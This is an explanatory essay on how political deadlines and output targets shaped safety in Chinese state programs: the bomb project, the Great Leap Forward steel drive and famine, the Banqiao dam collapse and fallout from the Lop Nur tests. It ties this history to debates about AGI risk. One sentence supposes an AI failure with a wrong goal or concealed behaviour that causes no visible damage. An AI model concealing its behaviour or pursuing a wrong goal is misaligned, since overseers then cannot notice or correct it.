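# Safety Culture Under Political Deadlines in Chinese State Technology Programs

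## Why does China's safety record matter to the debate about AGI?

Since the 1950s the Chinese state has run large technology programs to reach goals its leaders chose, including an atomic bomb, satellites, nuclear power stations and a high-speed rail network. Many worked to political deadlines, which are dates or output targets that leaders set for political reasons, such as an anniversary, a party congress or a leader's pledge, whether or not the technology would be ready. The programs' safety record is mixed. Some kept the harm they did secret for decades, while others had bad accidents, then changed how they worked and became much safer.

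This history is relevant again because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that the Chinese leadership now treats AGI as a goal of state planning, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Other observers read the same policies as a plan to spread ordinary applied AI through the economy. If Johnson is right, the earlier programs are some of the best available evidence of how the Chinese state would handle the dangers of developing AGI.

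### The whole-nation system

The Chinese term *juguo tizhi*, or whole-nation system, means concentrating the state's money, people and institutions on one priority goal. Its model case is "two bombs, one satellite". Gao (2024), writing for the state broadcaster CGTN in *China's 'Two Bombs and One Satellite' legacy fuels nuclear, space advancement*, explains that the phrase refers to the atomic bomb, the intercontinental ballistic missile and the satellite that China developed in the 1960s and early 1970s. China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. Wikipedia's *Two Bombs, One Satellite* dates the first hydrogen bomb test to June 17, 1967, and the first satellite launch to April 24, 1970.

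That was fast for a poor country with a rudimentary science base. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) explains that the leadership could afford very few projects, so it gave major funding only to those it thought vital to national security. Top party leaders ran these projects directly, working through the Central Special Commission from 1962, and could draw materials, staff and whole institutions from across the country. The weapons scientists could not get foreign technology, so they had to invent more than their colleagues in civilian industry, who mostly copied. The leadership could easily justify all of this because of the threat of war.

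When one small group sets the goal, supplies the money and judges the result, an engineer with safety concerns has no one outside the chain of command to tell. But if that group decides that a fault matters, it can order everyone to fix it quickly.

The whole-nation system lost its privileged place under Deng Xiaoping, who turned the country toward economic growth, but Xi Jinping has rebuilt it. In 2016 Xi told leading scientists that China's greatest advantage was its ability to concentrate effort on "doing big things." The party's Central Committee called for a "new" whole-nation system in 2019, and in 2023 the party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission, which in Cheung's view brings the management of Chinese science almost back to its Cold War form. The new system differs from the old one mainly in its use of markets. Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System'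 Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* describes private firms and venture capital working alongside ministries, state companies and national laboratories, and notes that Xi credits the system with the Chang'e-4 and Chang'e-5 moon missions.

Inside China, the bomb program still serves as a model. Jiang (2025), in *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system*, discusses a variant of the slogan that replaces the satellite with a nuclear submarine. He describes five "front armies" of science (industrial ministries, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, universities, defence institutes and local bodies) fighting a war of annihilation against the technical problems. He recommends this approach for today's advanced weapons and for fields far beyond weaponry.

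### How a deadline reaches an engineer

China's leadership manages the officials between it and the workshop through cadre evaluation, which scores them against targets and decides their promotion. *Changing Cadre Incentives* (The Diplomat, 2024), drawing on the political scientists Kevin O'Brien and Li Lianjiang, distinguishes hard targets, which are binding and measurable, from soft targets, which are neither. Local leaders neglect soft targets because they count for less. Some hard targets also carry a veto, so an official who misses one loses credit for everything else. Economic growth was long the most important hard target, and in many places it worked as a veto.

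Targets also tend to rise as they pass down through the levels of government. SCCEI's *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, a Stanford University brief on research by Jeffery Chang, Yuheng Wang and Wei Xiong, follows the growth target through the five tiers of Chinese government. Beijing announces a national target each March, provinces typically choose a higher one, and cities often set theirs higher still. Officials do this because their superiors assess them partly on whether they meet or beat the target. People at the lowest level may therefore face a more demanding target than the one the central leadership set.

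Wang (2018) argues in *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era* that the ranking of hard, soft and veto targets no longer captures how evaluation works under Xi, so the ranking is a more reliable guide to the 1990s and 2000s than to the present. These findings also concern local officials and economic growth, and rocket designers are not responsible for a county's GDP. Evidence from the rocket programs themselves is needed to tell whether similar pressure existed there.

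If it did, it could have arrived in any of three ways. One is a fixed date. Testing comes near the end of most projects, so when the early stages run late and the date cannot move, there is less time for testing. A fixed date also tends to reverse the burden of proof. Normally the people who want to launch have to show that the rocket is safe, but a week before a national anniversary, the person who wants to wait may have to show that it is dangerous.

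Promotion targets put pressure on the engineer's boss. Managers who are promoted for tonnes of steel produced or kilometres of track laid get no credit for preventing accidents, and they will be tempted to see a day of inspections as a day of lost output.

The penalty for bad news also matters once somebody has found a fault. If reporting it would end their career, they have a reason to keep quiet, and their superiors go on making decisions from paperwork that looks fine. Concealment can happen without a deadline, but a deadline makes it worse because bad news is most unwelcome just before the date.

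### Safety culture and mission assurance

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in a report on the international review of the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The term came into wide use without an agreed meaning, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensure nuclear safety issues have overriding priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". For technology in general, it can be defined more plainly as the habits and incentives that determine whether people in an organisation report hazards and can stop work because of them.

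The panel expected operators to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it listed signs of a safety culture that an outsider could check. Several are relevant to deadline pressure. One is a written policy that puts safety above production and project schedules when they conflict. Others are rewards that do not depend on output alone, and discipline for gross negligence that does not encourage people to conceal errors. Under the IAEA text, governments should also give regulators enough staff, money and power to work without undue interference. That is hard to do when the same state sets the goal, owns the plant and employs the inspector.

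Mission assurance is work to make a mission succeed, as distinct from protecting workers and bystanders. An engineer who checks a valve four times so that a satellite reaches orbit is doing mission assurance. Protecting the public requires other measures, such as moving villagers out from under the flight path. The two goals nearly coincide in civil aviation, since a crash that destroys the aircraft also kills the passengers. But an atmospheric nuclear test produces fallout even when it goes exactly to plan. An improvement in reliability is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a program has become safer for the people around it.

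### The case for expecting a catastrophe

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley put China's accident record at the centre of their argument about AI in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in May 2023. Both worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argue that the danger of AI accidents "is most severe in China" and give three main reasons.

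One problem Drexel and Kelley identify is what they call disaster amnesia. In the United States, they argue, accidents fill the news, frighten the public and lead to new rules, as in Ohio, where legislators took up safety regulation after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in 2023. In China, they say, censors stop this process early. Even the scandals that became public, such as the poisoned infant formula of 2008 and the high-speed train collision near Wenzhou in 2011, brought scapegoats and loud promises of reform but, they judge, had little effect on public safety. They argue that a population that never hears about technological failures becomes very optimistic about technology. They cite a 2022 Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents, compared with 35 percent of Americans, thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel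 and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley added that optimism is not necessarily dangerous in itself, but that she worries about the censorship and loose safety culture that feed it.

China aims to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Drexel and Kelley expect a country rushing to catch up to accept more risk than the country in front. Their main precedent is the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's drive for steel and collective farming, which ended in a famine that killed an estimated 30 million people between 1959 and 1961.

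The article's remaining reason is that when something goes wrong, officials who fear for their posts suppress early warnings, and a containable accident grows. In the 1990s, at least one million people contracted HIV through the blood trade while local officials concealed reports, and many of those officials were later promoted. The article finds the same pattern in SARS and COVID-19.

The examples are strong evidence of concealment but weaker evidence of haste, at least if haste means rushing to meet a political deadline. The Great Leap fits that description. But the 1996 crash of a rocket into a Chinese town followed what Drexel and Kelley describe as a rush to profit from commercial launches. They name no deadline behind the blood scandal or SARS, and He Jiankui, the scientist whose gene-edited babies are another of their examples, worked in secret. Their article is mostly about new pathogens,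 cyberattacks that spread out of control, and financial market crashes, which are nearer dangers than AGI. They deliberately set aside the dispute about superhuman AI, so applying their conclusion to AGI requires a further inference.

Drexel and Kelley anticipate the objection that Beijing regulates AI more readily than Washington, and answer that many of the Chinese rules exist to keep companies obedient and information under control. They also expect the objection that Chinese developers trail American ones, and answer that Chinese firms can copy or steal advanced models and strip out the safeguards. They grant that an AI disaster could happen anywhere and urge American companies to do more about safety.

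Later work from the same think tank kept the diagnosis but favored a more competitive policy. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Drexel and Caleb Withers, refers to an "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) calls China's deficient safety culture probably the greatest source of catastrophic AI risk among those it considers, and suggests that outcompeting China in the spread of AI may achieve more than limited safety agreements. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that talk of an arms race with China is being used to justify discarding well-tested methods of risk assessment, and cites the *Foreign Affairs* article among its examples. That seems a little harsh on an article that asked for more attention to safety, though the complaint is fairer when applied to the later strategy. If the claim about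 China's safety culture is wrong or only half right, an argument for racing loses some of its support.

### The rival reading

The rival reading is that Chinese programs have learned quickly from accidents that nobody could overlook. After its launch failures of the 1990s, the space industry adopted closed-loop failure review, a procedure that keeps a fault open until engineers have located, explained, reproduced and fixed it, and checked for it elsewhere. The government suspended approvals of new nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Chinese airlines crashed often in the early 1990s but later built one of the world's better safety records. On this view, a centralised state can impose a remedy on a whole industry at once.

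The two readings disagree most sharply about how people learn from accidents. Drexel and Kelley think change comes when the public hears of a disaster, gets angry and forces it. On the rival reading, institutions can learn without public pressure. An aviation regulator can study a flight recorder and change the training rules whether or not any newspaper prints the findings, so censorship need not stop the lesson. I think neither route is reliable when lower-level officials hide the accident from the central government as well as the public. Both also depend on somebody noticing the accident, and a hidden AI failure, such as a wrong goal or concealed behaviour, causes no visible damage when it arises.

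Views of AI in China have also been changing. Drexel said in the Webster interview that Chinese writers on AI safety seemed "somewhat peripheral". The Carnegie Endowment (2024), another Washington think tank, reported a significant shift over the previous two years in how China's AI community views and discusses AI safety. Discussing safety is easier than delaying a project for it, and a change in what researchers say may or may not alter what a laboratory does when a deadline is near.

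### Four questions for each case

The programs differ too much for anyone to choose between these readings based on general claims about "the Chinese system." Readers can compare the programs more easily by asking whether deadline pressure is documented or inferred, who was harmed, who could stop the work, and whether the correction lasted.

Pressure is documented if an order, memoir, inquiry or other record shows that a date or target changed a decision about safety. It is inferred if the only evidence is the accident's suspicious timing. The distinction matters in China because the political calendar has so many anniversaries, congresses and closing years of five-year plans that almost any accident will fall near one.

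Looking at who is harmed helps to separate mission assurance from protection of the public. A program has an obvious reason to change when it loses its own rocket, its paying customers or its passengers. Farmers downwind or downrange may have no way to make the program respond to their losses, and it can keep succeeding while it harms them.

Authority to stop the work has to exist in practice as well as in the rules. The useful evidence is a case where an engineer, inspector or regulator held up a project that the leadership wanted, and what happened to that person afterwards.

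The months after a disaster are a poor guide to whether a correction will last. Chinese authorities often respond with campaign-style governance, short and intense drives that override routine procedure and then subside. Accident figures may improve while the drive continues. A better test is whether the correction still holds years later, when the officials who ordered it have moved on and a new deadline is approaching.

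## How did output targets lead to disaster in the Great Leap Forward?

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, organising peasants into communes and setting them to work on steel, dams and grain at the same time. The pressure to meet output targets is well documented because the targets and many of the orders that conveyed them survive.

### The steel target

China made 5.35 million tons of steel in 1957. On September 1, 1958, with four months of the year left, Chinese newspapers published a Politburo decision to double that to 10.7 million tons in 1958, according to a 1959 installment of the official news column *Round the Week*.

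Mao expected output to rise much further. In one talk, printed in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, he thought 30 to 40 million tons a year possible within three years. Project Syndicate's *China's Excess-Capacity Nightmare* (2009) puts his hopes higher, at 80 to 100 million tons by 1962. The same talk suggests that ambitions could grow as they passed up the hierarchy as well as down. Mao said that an official from Henan province coined a slogan about three years of hard struggle, the leadership adopted it for the countryside, and then somebody, "we don't know when", extended it to the whole country.

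The plan began sensibly. The historian of technology Donald Wagner recounts in *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel* that engineers met in June 1957 and recommended small modern blast furnaces, sized to local needs. Later that year the party turned on its critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign, and engineers and economists who warned of predictable problems lost their posts or rank. The economic plan for 1958 included 14 small and medium-sized metal works, but in April the government called for 13,000. Officials claimed 50,000 by the end of July, 240,000 in August and 350,000 by mid-September, though it is unclear how many produced anything significant.

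In September Mao visited a small traditional ironworks in Anhui province that looked easy for anyone to build, and on September 29 he urged the whole population to make iron in what became known as backyard furnaces. MacroPolo (2018) estimates that the steel drive took in about 100 million people, or 40 percent of the labour force, in a country whose steel industry had employed fewer than four million. Households gave up their pots and pans. But traditional furnaces were hard to run. Operators judged the melt by sound, smell and colour, a skill that took a long apprenticeship to learn, and the people who had served one mostly lived in the poorest and most isolated districts.

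China met its steel target on paper, but only 8 million tons of the steel, about 75 percent, was usable, and the campaign lost roughly 20 billion yuan, according to Shine, the online edition of the *Shanghai Daily*. Premier Zhou Enlai reported in August 1959 that China had made 13.69 million tons of pig iron in 1958, 9.5 million of it in modern plants. He left out another 4 to 5 million tons that could not be made into steel. By these figures, about half the iron from the small furnaces was unusable for steelmaking.

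Wagner objects that most histories confuse the backyard furnaces, which lasted only a couple of months, with three older or better designs that did contribute something. He also thinks much of the iron later found rusting had been left there more because of poor transport than poor smelting. He has a point, since even the 8 million tons of usable steel was about 50% more than the 1957 output. The greater harm from the steel drive came from taking labour out of the fields.

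### Launching satellites

Cai Mingliang, a rural official in Jiangxi province in 1958, describes in his memoir *全民大煉鋼鐵* ("The Whole People Smelt Steel") how teams competed by inspecting and ranking one another (蔡, 2010). They planted red flags for the leaders and pulled up the black flags of the laggards. His region's grain target was 1,000 *jin* per *mu*, or about 7.5 tonnes per hectare. His brigade had good irrigation, and he thought it could reach the target with more manure, better seed and closer planting.

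Then another county reported harvests of tens of thousands of *jin* per *mu*, with rice so dense that an egg laid on top would not fall through. Cai and his colleagues could hardly believe it. He explains that people there had dug up nearly ripe rice from several fields and replanted it in one.

People described announcing such a record as "launching a satellite", after the Soviet Sputnik of 1957. Industrial officials did it too. Yang Weiping's work report to a Henan party congress in December 1958 claimed that the province's pig iron output had risen from 3,600 tons to 2 million in a single year. An official who honestly reported 1,000 *jin* beside claims like these would have looked like a failure or, worse, a sceptic.

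Exaggerated harvest reports mattered because the state took grain from the countryside in compulsory deliveries, known as procurement, to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery. A county that had claimed a huge harvest could not easily say it had too little grain to deliver.

Officials had also under-reported harvests for years. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, note that local leaders often did this to keep grain for their villages or themselves, and that the government campaigned against the practice. When true reports of shortage began to arrive, Mao and his followers did not believe them, because they had learned over those years that villages claiming to have no grain were hiding it.

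### Peng Dehuai at Lushan

The best chance to correct the policy came in July 1959, when the party leadership met at Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister and a hero of the revolution, set out his concerns in a private letter to Mao. Meng and colleagues know of no other high-level leader who raised the possibility of famine. Other leaders replied that output had not fallen, or that any fall was due to lax enforcement of collective farming. Mao circulated the letter, treated it as an attack on the party, removed Peng from office and began a new campaign against "right opportunists".

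After that, provincial officials with bad news to report knew what had happened to a marshal of the army. Mao had also cut the meetings of the Politburo's Standing Committee, the small group that made nearly all procurement decisions, from two a week to six a year.

Time reported in 1959 that the Chinese government had admitted to vastly inflating its 1958 results and had lowered its goals for 1959. The boasting resumed about two months later. Time's *Red China the Numbers Game* reported new claims that included a 67 percent rise in steel output over nine months. When the state procured grain in autumn 1959, it took no account of Peng's warning. Village grain stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. The government began a systematic response only that summer, about a year after Lushan, and sent large amounts of grain back to the countryside in 1961.

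### How many people died, and why

Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale, to 45 million, by the historian Frank Dikötter, with Judith Banister's at 30 million. All are estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, so they depend on which years count as normal and how many deaths went unregistered. Coale stayed close to the official death rates, Banister raised them to account for missing deaths, and Dikötter worked from party archives. The government's efforts to minimise the toll make it harder to establish.

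Two quantitative studies try to explain the deaths. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) compared provincial leaders who were full members of the party's Central Committee with those who were alternate members, one rank below. Farley (2011) relays the reasoning in *Displays of Loyalty*. Full members had little chance of promotion to the Politburo, because it had only about 20 seats and veterans of the revolution held most of them. Alternate members could realistically hope to become full members, so they had more to gain by pleasing Mao. Kung and Chen found that the amount of grain taken beyond a normal level was about 3 percent higher in provinces led by alternate members, and about 1.1 more people per thousand died there. They attributed 16.83 percent of the excess death rate to rank alone.

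That result is now in serious doubt. The *American Political Science Review*, which published it, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the article may contain errors, including wrongly calculated indicators, that make its core findings unreliable. The authors say the original data are unavailable. One of them, Kung, used a stronger design in *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), comparing leaders just above and just below the line between the two ranks, who should otherwise have been similar. The procurement gap between them was three times the average gap. The career explanation remains plausible, but the 16.83 percent figure should carry little weight.

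Using data on 19 provinces, Meng and colleagues calculated that the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day after the state procured grain from the 1959 harvest, nearly three times the 804 they think necessary to prevent deaths. There was enough food in total, so some places must have had far less than others. Yet more people died in the provinces that grew more grain per head. Because officials had falsified harvest figures, the researchers estimated output from weather, soil, land and population, and checked the pattern against the number of survivors in the 1990 census.

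Their explanation is that the state fixed each region's deliveries in advance, using harvest data that were often two or more years old, and could not lower them when the crop failed. They illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. In a normal year region A grows 250 tons and region B 170. One year in five, both lose a fifth of the crop. The planners, who want everyone to eat equally on average, fix the deliveries accordingly:

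| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest (tons) | 250 | 170 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 |
| Fixed delivery to the state | 106 | 29 |
| Left after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 |
| Left after a bad harvest | 94 | 107 |

The city receives 134 tons either way. In the bad year, the better farming region goes hungry while the poorer one does not, although the three places together have enough food.

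To test this on the real famine, the economists projected what planners would have expected each province to grow and subtracted what it actually grew. Deaths were higher where this gap was larger. By their rough calculation, inflexible procurement accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths. After allowing for farm productivity, they also found that provinces which pursued the Leap more zealously did not suffer noticeably more. This suggests that fanatical local officials were a smaller part of the problem than is usually assumed, although the Leap's policies did help to cut harvests across the country.

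The inflated reports may therefore have mattered less than the lack of any way to revise a number once the leadership had fixed it. Meng and colleagues see the two explanations as complementary, because exaggerated harvest reports would have raised the next targets. Either way, more honest village officials would not have been enough unless their superiors could act on their reports.

The correction to grain policy lasted. The state's share of the harvest fell to about 10 percent by 1965 and stayed below 20 percent for two decades, and China has had no famine since. Publicly, the government blamed the famine on the weather and corrupt local officials.

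### Banqiao, seventeen years later

Some of the Leap's harm came long after the campaign ended. On the night of August 7, 1975, after three days of typhoon rain, the Banqiao Dam in Henan collapsed and released about 600 million cubic metres of water.

Engineers built the Banqiao Dam in 1952, before the Leap. When cracks appeared, they strengthened and raised it to Soviet specifications, and the Association of State Dam Safety Officials says it became known as the "Iron Dam". The damage during the Leap was to the river system around the dam. Human Rights Watch, drawing on official and unofficial documents, describes a policy of putting water storage ahead of everything else. Henan gained more than a hundred dams in 1958 and 1959, while officials neglected dredging and dikes and let people settle on land always left empty for floodwater.

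Chen Xing, one of China's leading hydrologists, warned that if a dam failed, the water would have nowhere to go. He had designed the nearby Suya Lake reservoir with twelve sluice gates. In 1958 a provincial water official called the design "too conservative" and cut the number to five. Many accounts wrongly place this cut at Banqiao. Chen kept criticising the policy, and the party denounced him as a "right-wing opportunist" and removed him from his job.

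By 1975 officials had allowed Banqiao to hold 32 million cubic metres more than its safe capacity. Silt partly blocked its gates, and on the evening before the dam failed, local authorities met to discuss the danger to other dams without mentioning Banqiao. Political pressure is documented at Suya Lake, where an official cut a safety margin in pursuit of ever higher targets, but its link to the Banqiao disaster is less direct. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Dam Failure Case Study Banqiao Dam China 1975* puts the rainfall at more than 64 inches in three days, about three times what the designers had planned for, so a better-managed dam might have failed too. Even then, with better management the water would probably have drained sooner and more people would have survived the following weeks.

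Estimates of the death toll from the Banqiao Dam collapse differ partly because of deaths in the weeks after the flood. A 1989 water ministry study, printed in only 1,500 copies, gave 85,600 dead, which seems to count deaths in the first hours. The second volume, published in 1992, lowered the figure to 26,000 and called the earlier one an error without explanation. The Economic Observer's *The Forgotten Legacy of the Banqiao Dam Collapse* gives 171,000. In 1987, eight senior Chinese water experts who opposed the planned Three Gorges Dam estimated about 230,000, which apparently includes deaths from disease and hunger among people trapped by the flood.

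The press reported none of this at the time. Chinese officials kept the casualty figures secret until a seminar in Beijing in 2005, according to *230,000 Died in a Dam Collapse That China Kept Secret for Years* (Higginbottom, 2019). Chen had by then long been back in favour. Five days after the collapse he flew over the flood with a vice-premier and persuaded the government to blow up several surviving structures to let the water out. The water minister accepted personal responsibility at a conference some months later, but according to the journalist whose account Human Rights Watch relies on, the dam-building policy continued for more than another decade.

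### Peasants and specialists

The steel drive is a poor model for an elite technical program. Peasants with no training ran the backyard furnaces, and nobody could check hundreds of thousands of reports. Faking a result was much harder in the bomb program, because nobody could report a success if the bomb did not explode. Modern steel plants also did far better than the backyard furnaces under the same target.

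Expertise and rank gave less protection against the other failures. Peng was as senior as a critic could be, and Chen knew more about Henan's rivers than the official who overruled him. Suya Lake is the closer precedent for a program run by specialists, because it was a proper engineering project whose qualified designer identified the hazard but lost the argument to an official with a target to meet.

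## What did atmospheric nuclear testing at Lop Nur do to the people of Xinjiang?

China conducted all its nuclear tests at Lop Nur, in the deserts of Xinjiang, from October 16, 1964, to July 29, 1996. Xinjiang, in western China, is the homeland of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. Fallout from the atmospheric tests drifted east into Gansu province and northwest across Xinjiang into Kazakhstan. Nobody knows how many people it harmed. A Chinese military official spoke of "a few deaths", while a Japanese physicist estimated 194,000.

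### The size of the program

*Summary of Health and Environmental Impacts of Nuclear Testing* (Makhijani and Ruff, 2022) counts 45 tests, 23 atmospheric and 22 underground. Atomic Archive's *China's Nuclear Tests* lists 47, and Luk's *Radium, biophysics, and radiobiology* mentions a count of 44, with 22 in the atmosphere. Such lists usually differ over whether to include failed devices and whether to count two explosions set off together as one test or two.

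The differences hardly matter for health, because a few very large explosions made up most of the total. Makhijani and Ruff estimate that the atmospheric tests released as much energy as 20.7 million tons of TNT, or 20.7 megatons. About 12.7 megatons came from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, which creates most of the radioactivity in fallout. By Atomic Archive's figures, the nine tests between 1966 and 1970 produced more than half of the program's total yield. The last atmospheric test took place on October 16, 1980.

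Makhijani and Ruff also write that China's fission yield was roughly a tenth of that at the American test site in Nevada. They seem to have reversed the ratio. *Estimation of Doses*, by Bouville, Anspaugh and colleagues, puts the atmospheric tests in Nevada at about one megaton in all, so China's fission yield was more than ten times as large. But the amount of fallout that lands on people nearby also depends on the height of the explosion. When a fireball touches the ground, it sucks up soil, and heavy radioactive grains fall nearby within hours. A bomb that explodes high in the air leaves fine particles that spread around the world and fall thinly over months or years.

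### The deadline and Zhou Enlai's rule

China's first nuclear test had a political deadline, but it was somewhat flexible. In 1962 the ministry in charge of nuclear weapons proposed testing a bomb in 1964, or in the first half of 1965 at the latest, and Mao approved the plan. In the final weeks the test team chose the day based on the weather forecast and could still change it if the wind was wrong.

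The program continued to move quickly afterwards. Luk cites a comparison by Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, who noted that China went from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb in less than three years, while the United States took more than seven. That pace gives reason to suspect that deadline pressure affected safety at Lop Nur, but this is an inference, and the pace does not show that the schedule overrode a decision about fallout.

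Premier Zhou Enlai chaired the Central Special Commission, which ran the program. His sixteen-character rule for the weapons scientists was to be serious and conscientious, thorough and careful, steady and reliable, and to leave nothing to chance. The rule was well suited to getting a complicated device to work the first time, but it did not mention the people downwind.

The program took some precautions against fallout. According to Bouville and colleagues, the testers released balloons before a test to predict where the cloud would go, and afterwards flew an aircraft back and forth to find it and measure the radiation. The health ministry set up 45 monitoring stations around the country in the early 1960s. There is much less evidence that anyone used this information to protect residents. A witness quoted in Nuclear Risks' *Lop Nor, China* remembered months when people could not eat vegetables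 or fruit. The witness said the authorities eventually stopped bothering with the restrictions but went on testing.

In 1989, the military official who mentioned a few deaths also said that China had paid great attention to possible accidents and had suffered no large disasters. Makhijani and Ruff point out that his statement covers accidents but not routine fallout. Zhou's rule was mission assurance, and it did far more to protect the test than the residents.

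### How fallout becomes a dose

A fission explosion creates many radioactive substances, most of which decay within minutes. The rest can harm people in two main ways. Fallout on the ground gives off gamma rays, which irradiate anyone nearby. People also take in fallout, mostly through food and drink. Milk is often the most important source. When cows graze on contaminated grass, iodine-131 passes into their milk and then collects in the thyroid glands of people who drink it. Children have smaller thyroids, so the same amount of iodine gives them a larger dose. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so within a few months little is left to cause harm or to measure.

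Makhijani and Ruff, drawing on a 1999 international scientific review, note that herders were probably at greater risk than townspeople because they spent their days outdoors, drank melted snow and consumed a lot of milk. People in some of the affected provinces also had little iodine in their diet, which makes the thyroid absorb more radioactive iodine.

To reconstruct a dose, scientists start with the fission yield and the height of the explosion, which determine how much radioactive material came down nearby. They use wind records to work out where the cloud went and when it arrived. As an example with invented figures, suppose a village lies 400 kilometres downwind and the wind blows at 40 kilometres an hour. The fallout arrives after 10 hours, and a meter outdoors then reads 0.02 milligrays (mGy) an hour. The milligray measures the energy that radiation deposits.

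Fallout decays quickly at first. By a standard rule of thumb, the dose rate drops tenfold each time the fallout's age increases sevenfold, so after 70 hours the meter would read 0.002 mGy an hour. If the decay continues in this way, the total outdoor dose is about five times the first reading multiplied by the arrival time:

5 × 0.02 × 10 = 1 mGy

The villagers are not outdoors all day. If they spend 80 percent of their time inside, where the walls let through a fifth of the radiation, they receive 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.36 of the outdoor dose. Multiplying by 0.7 converts the result to millisieverts (mSv), which measure the likely harm to the whole body:

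1 × 0.36 × 0.7 = 0.25 mSv

That is about a tenth of what an average person receives from natural sources in a year. The calculation depends heavily on the meter reading. Without one, researchers have to estimate the reading from the yield, height and wind, and any error carries through to the dose. The village may have received almost nothing if the cloud actually passed 50 kilometres to the north, or many times the estimated dose if rain brought the cloud down there.

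### China's measurements

*Radioactive Heaven and Earth* (1991), by the physicians' group IPPNW and the research institute IEER, reported that France and China were the only major nuclear powers that had published nothing about fallout from their atmospheric tests. It blamed a conflict of interest found in every country that tested: governments made the agencies that built the weapons responsible for assessing the harm.

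China released some data at a workshop in Beijing in 1996. Bouville and colleagues report that the outdoor dose from all the important tests averaged 0.18 mGy in towns 400 to 800 kilometres downwind of Lop Nur. Converted as in the village example, this is about 0.045 mSv, or roughly a week of natural radiation. (Their figure is 0.044, presumably because of rounding.) Adult thyroid doses ranged from 0.06 mGy in Taiyuan to 2.5 mGy in Lanzhou, and infants received about ten times as much. A dose of 25 mGy to an infant's thyroid may slightly raise the risk of cancer later, but it is far too small to make a child ill at once.

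These doses are low and agree reasonably well with a Chinese computer model of the fallout. But the towns, which include Yumen and Jiayuguan, are in Gansu, and the cities with published iodine readings are in Gansu or other provinces outside Xinjiang. The outdoor measurements were also all taken at least 400 kilometres from the test site, and the heaviest fallout from a ground-level explosion lands much closer. The 1999 review added that nobody had investigated some of the groups in northern China most likely to have received high doses. The Chinese data therefore make mass deaths in the Gansu towns very unlikely, but they provide almost no evidence about Xinjiang.

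### The estimate of 194,000 deaths

The best-known estimate for Xinjiang comes from Jun Takada, a physicist at Sapporo Medical University in Japan. Scientific American's *Did China's Nuclear Tests Kill Thousands and Doom Future Generations?* describes his method. In the early 1990s, scientists in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had tested bombs at Semipalatinsk, invited him to evaluate the hazard from the Chinese tests. He built a computer model from Soviet records of explosion sizes and wind speeds, and from radiation levels measured in Kazakhstan between 1995 and 2002. China did not let him in, so he extended the model across the border and combined it with Xinjiang's population density.

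Takada calculated that 194,000 people would have died of acute radiation exposure and that about 1.2 million received doses high enough to cause leukaemia, other cancers or damage to a fetus. He called his estimate "a conservative minimum".

Other figures are much higher or lower. The Epoch Times' *Chinese Nuclear Tests Allegedly Caused 750,000 Deaths* (2009) attributed the death toll in its title to a talk by Takada, along with a count of 46 surface tests, which cannot be right because about half the tests were underground. *The nuclear imperialism-necropolitics nexus* (Alexis-Martin, 2019) cites an estimate that only 60,000 people were exposed at all, a twentieth of Takada's 1.2 million.

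There are good reasons to doubt the estimate of 194,000 deaths. It comes from a model, and nobody has checked it against measurements or death records in Xinjiang. Acute radiation sickness usually kills only at doses of several thousand milligrays, more than 10,000 times the average in the Gansu towns. Such doses are possible close to a large explosion at ground level, but whole villages would then have fallen ill together, with vomiting and hair loss, and many people would have died within weeks. Most testimony from Xinjiang is about dust, cancers and birth defects. Officials did hide a death toll of similar size after the Banqiao Dam collapse, but survivors of that disaster knew what had caused the deaths.

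The height of the explosions is another weak point. A Japanese review of the evidence, *中国の核実験と周辺住民の被曝* ("Chinese Nuclear Tests and the Exposure of Nearby Residents", 2010), accepts that the toll was very high and links it mainly to three large explosions at ground level. According to Chinese accounts, however, the hydrogen bomb of June 1967 was dropped from the air and exploded nearly three kilometres up. If the model treated air bursts as ground bursts, it greatly overstated the local fallout. Fallout models are now good enough to study hypothetical attacks. *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks* (Philippe and Stepanov, 2023) examines a US attack on new missile silos near Yumen and Hami, a city in eastern Xinjiang. Applying such a model to the old tests would still require the correct yields and heights.

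The tests may still have caused harm. Enver Tohti, a Uyghur doctor, told Scientific American that when he was a schoolboy in the summer of 1973, earth fell from a still sky for three days, and his teacher said there was a storm on Saturn. As a doctor, he later saw what seemed far too many cancers and deformed babies, but his superiors warned doctors not to look into it. After leaving China in 1998, he smuggled a British documentary team into Xinjiang disguised as tourists. They found medical records showing cancer rates 30 to 35 percent above the national average.

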